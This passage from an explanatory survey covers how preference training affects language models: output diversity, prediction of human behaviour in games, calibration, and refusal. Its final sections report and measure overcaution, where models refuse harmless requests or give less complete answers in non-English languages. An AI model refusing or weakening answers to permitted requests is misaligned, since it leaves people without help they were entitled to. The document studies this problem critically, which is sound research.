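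Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, but the probabilities may not be what helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking only for many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, asking only for answers scored 92.8% for coverage and verbalized sampling scored 87.2%. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, verbalized sampling scored slightly higher, 93.8% to 92.4%.

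Less variety is a defect only for some tasks. Two patients who ask about the same dose of the same drug should get the same answer, but two novelists who ask for a plot should get different ones. If the novelists get the same plot, neither is likely to notice, because each sees only one. Someone who judges responses in pairs can't notice the loss either, because it only shows up across many responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) raises the concern that people who keep reading similar text from language models will eventually think more alike.

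### Predicting what people do

Social scientists increasingly use language models as stand-ins for people, so the models have to reproduce even behavior that nobody would recommend. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested 120 open base models and their aligned versions on 10,050 real decisions people made in multi-round games. They gave each model the rules and history of the game and recorded the probability it assigned to each move the person could make next. They checked whether the base model's or the aligned model's probabilities correlated better with what people had done. They ran the same comparison on single-round games and on choices between lotteries.

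| Type of decision | Pairs in which the base model predicted better | Pairs in which the aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion by a seller | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Similar games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

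The totals vary because the researchers left out pairs whose predictions were too poor to compare. The differences in the repeated games were large as well as frequent. In bargaining, the base model's correlation with human decisions was typically 0.36 higher for models with at least 14 billion parameters. The advantage remained when both models received the same prompt format, and when they were told to predict what a human would do.

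The researchers think aligned models predict people's choices in repeated games less well than base models because the people who rate responses approve of fair and cooperative behavior, while real players also bluff and retaliate. In a one-round game, players have nothing to retaliate for, and their choices are closer to what game theory recommends, as are the aligned models' predictions. The advantage also shifts from aligned to base models within repeated games. In the first round of bargaining, aligned models predicted better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models predicted better in 82 pairs and aligned models in 4.

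The researchers argue that this pattern rules out forgetting as the main cause, because a model that had lost general ability would do worse everywhere. This is a good argument against a general loss, but a narrower loss is still possible. For instance, alignment might weaken a model's ability to follow a long history, which matters only in the repeated games. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, further SFT made some assistants worse at keeping track of a conversation. The study also used games in which people played against language models, though the researchers who collected the data did not tell the players for certain that their opponents were models.

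The change is mostly intended in an assistant, because someone who asks how to settle a dispute with a neighbour usually wants good advice, which may differ from what most people would do. But it is a defect for a researcher who simulates voters or customers, and it is easy to miss because a prediction that people will behave reasonably looks plausible.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. On multiple-choice questions, researchers usually take the probability the model gives to its chosen option as its confidence. Here is an invented model that answers 72 of 100 questions correctly both before and after preference training:

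| Stage | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90% | 40 | 36 | 90% | 0 |
| Before | 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 |
| Before | 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0 |
| After | 95% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 20 points |
| After | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its number of answers. It is 0 before training and 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16 afterwards, even though the accuracy score is the same.

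In an early example from a leading model, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that calibration error on a set of multiple-choice exam questions rose from 0.007 in the base model to 0.074 after post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes instruction tuning and RLHF as harmful to calibration even when they improve accuracy.

The mechanism resembles the one that reduces variety. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, and the reference model gives both the same probability. At β = 1, the best policy chooses A over B 73% of the time, as people do. At β = 0.2, it chooses A more than 99% of the time. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that the same thing happens on exam questions, where the aligned model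 puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is right.

This sharpening helps a model answer correctly more often. Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and the evidence gives A a 70% chance of being right. A model that always answers A will be right 70% of the time on such questions, while one that answers A 70% of the time and B the rest will be right 58% of the time. Training for correct answers therefore favours always answering A. After this training, the probability a model assigns to an answer indicates whether to give that answer, and no longer how likely it is to be right.

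Software may depend on these probabilities, even though a user who reads one answer never sees them. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) used a model's confidence to decide when to look something up before answering a trivia question. With better calibration, they could skip 42% of the lookups and still get 95% of the improvement in accuracy. Overconfidence is a defect for this use because it makes the software skip lookups it needs.

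### Repairing confidence

Both teams repaired calibration by training the models further after alignment. Xiao and colleagues trained aligned models on questions and answers from a particular subject, which mainly lowered their confidence in wrong answers. Across several models, calibration error fell from 14–20% to 2–7%. When the researchers pushed for higher accuracy, calibration worsened again. They then grouped the questions by the model's confidence, measured the accuracy of each group, and added a penalty that pulled confidence towards that accuracy.

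Xie and colleagues gave a Qwen assistant another round of SFT, which reduced its average calibration error on seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and direct preference optimisation on the same data made its confidence less reliable. For tasks with written answers, such as mathematics, SFT used correct solutions the model had written itself. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the solutions supplied with the problems lowered it to 83.1%. This fits the evidence that models forget less when they learn from their own outputs. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the result doesn't show that this extra SFT would improve calibration on an unfamiliar subject.

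A developer has to check accuracy and calibration together, because a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 25% to each of four options.

Most benchmarks also give developers little reason to care about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that benchmarks usually score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer scored −1, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model would do better to abstain.

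### Refusing harmless requests

Bai and colleagues found that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness, and needless refusals come partly from this conflict. A refusal is rarely the more harmful of two responses, so a model trained only to avoid harm can score well by refusing everything. If 50 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a model that refuses all 1,000 passes any test made from those 50 but gives no help with the other 950, such as a question about a tax form.

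Anthropic's data may have made this worse, because conversations tended to deteriorate when crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each turn. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this method explored bad behavior thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behavior. The comparisons showed which responses to avoid, but seldom what an excellent reply to a difficult request looks like.

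Mixing in the helpfulness data largely avoided the problem. Models trained on both kinds of data were very helpful, and much harder to provoke into harmful responses than models trained only to be helpful.

OpenAI also rewarded GPT-4 for both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, using a language model to classify its responses according to a written rubric. An early version of GPT-4 refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while a later version warned about smoking and then listed some places to look.

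Researchers now test for over-refusal with collections of harmless requests that look harmful, such as XSTest and OR-Bench. For example, a request might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that never refuses would get a perfect score, so these tests are informative only alongside tests with harmful requests. *Safety Tax* found that safety training can also make a model worse at reasoning, but an ordinary accuracy test would reveal that loss.

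Some needless refusals are worth accepting to prevent greater harm. If helping with a harmful request does 100 times as much damage as turning away a harmless one, a model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above about 1%, even though most of the people it refuses may be innocent. That could be sensible for questions about dangerous pathogens, but it makes no sense for questions about cheap cigarettes, where one answer can do little damage.

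Counting refusals can also miss much of the helpfulness that models lose to safety restrictions. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared four open models with versions that lacked these restrictions, using harmless but sensitive-looking requests in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. An AI judge chose the more helpful response in each pair, and the paper measured the loss as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the unrestricted version's response.

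This loss was generally larger in the other languages than in English, especially for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. On the hardest set of requests, the extra loss came mainly from refusals. On the other two sets, refusals explained little of it, and the restricted models often gave less practical and less complete answers. Users can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the question or looking elsewhere, but they may never notice that an answer is incomplete.

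Users of most non-English languages also got weaker protection from harmful responses. In some languages Qwen3 refused few harmless questions, but only because its safety training had little effect there. Caution about a grave harm can justify refusing some harmless questions, but it cannot justify these differences between languages, because asking a harmless question in Korean does not make it more dangerous.
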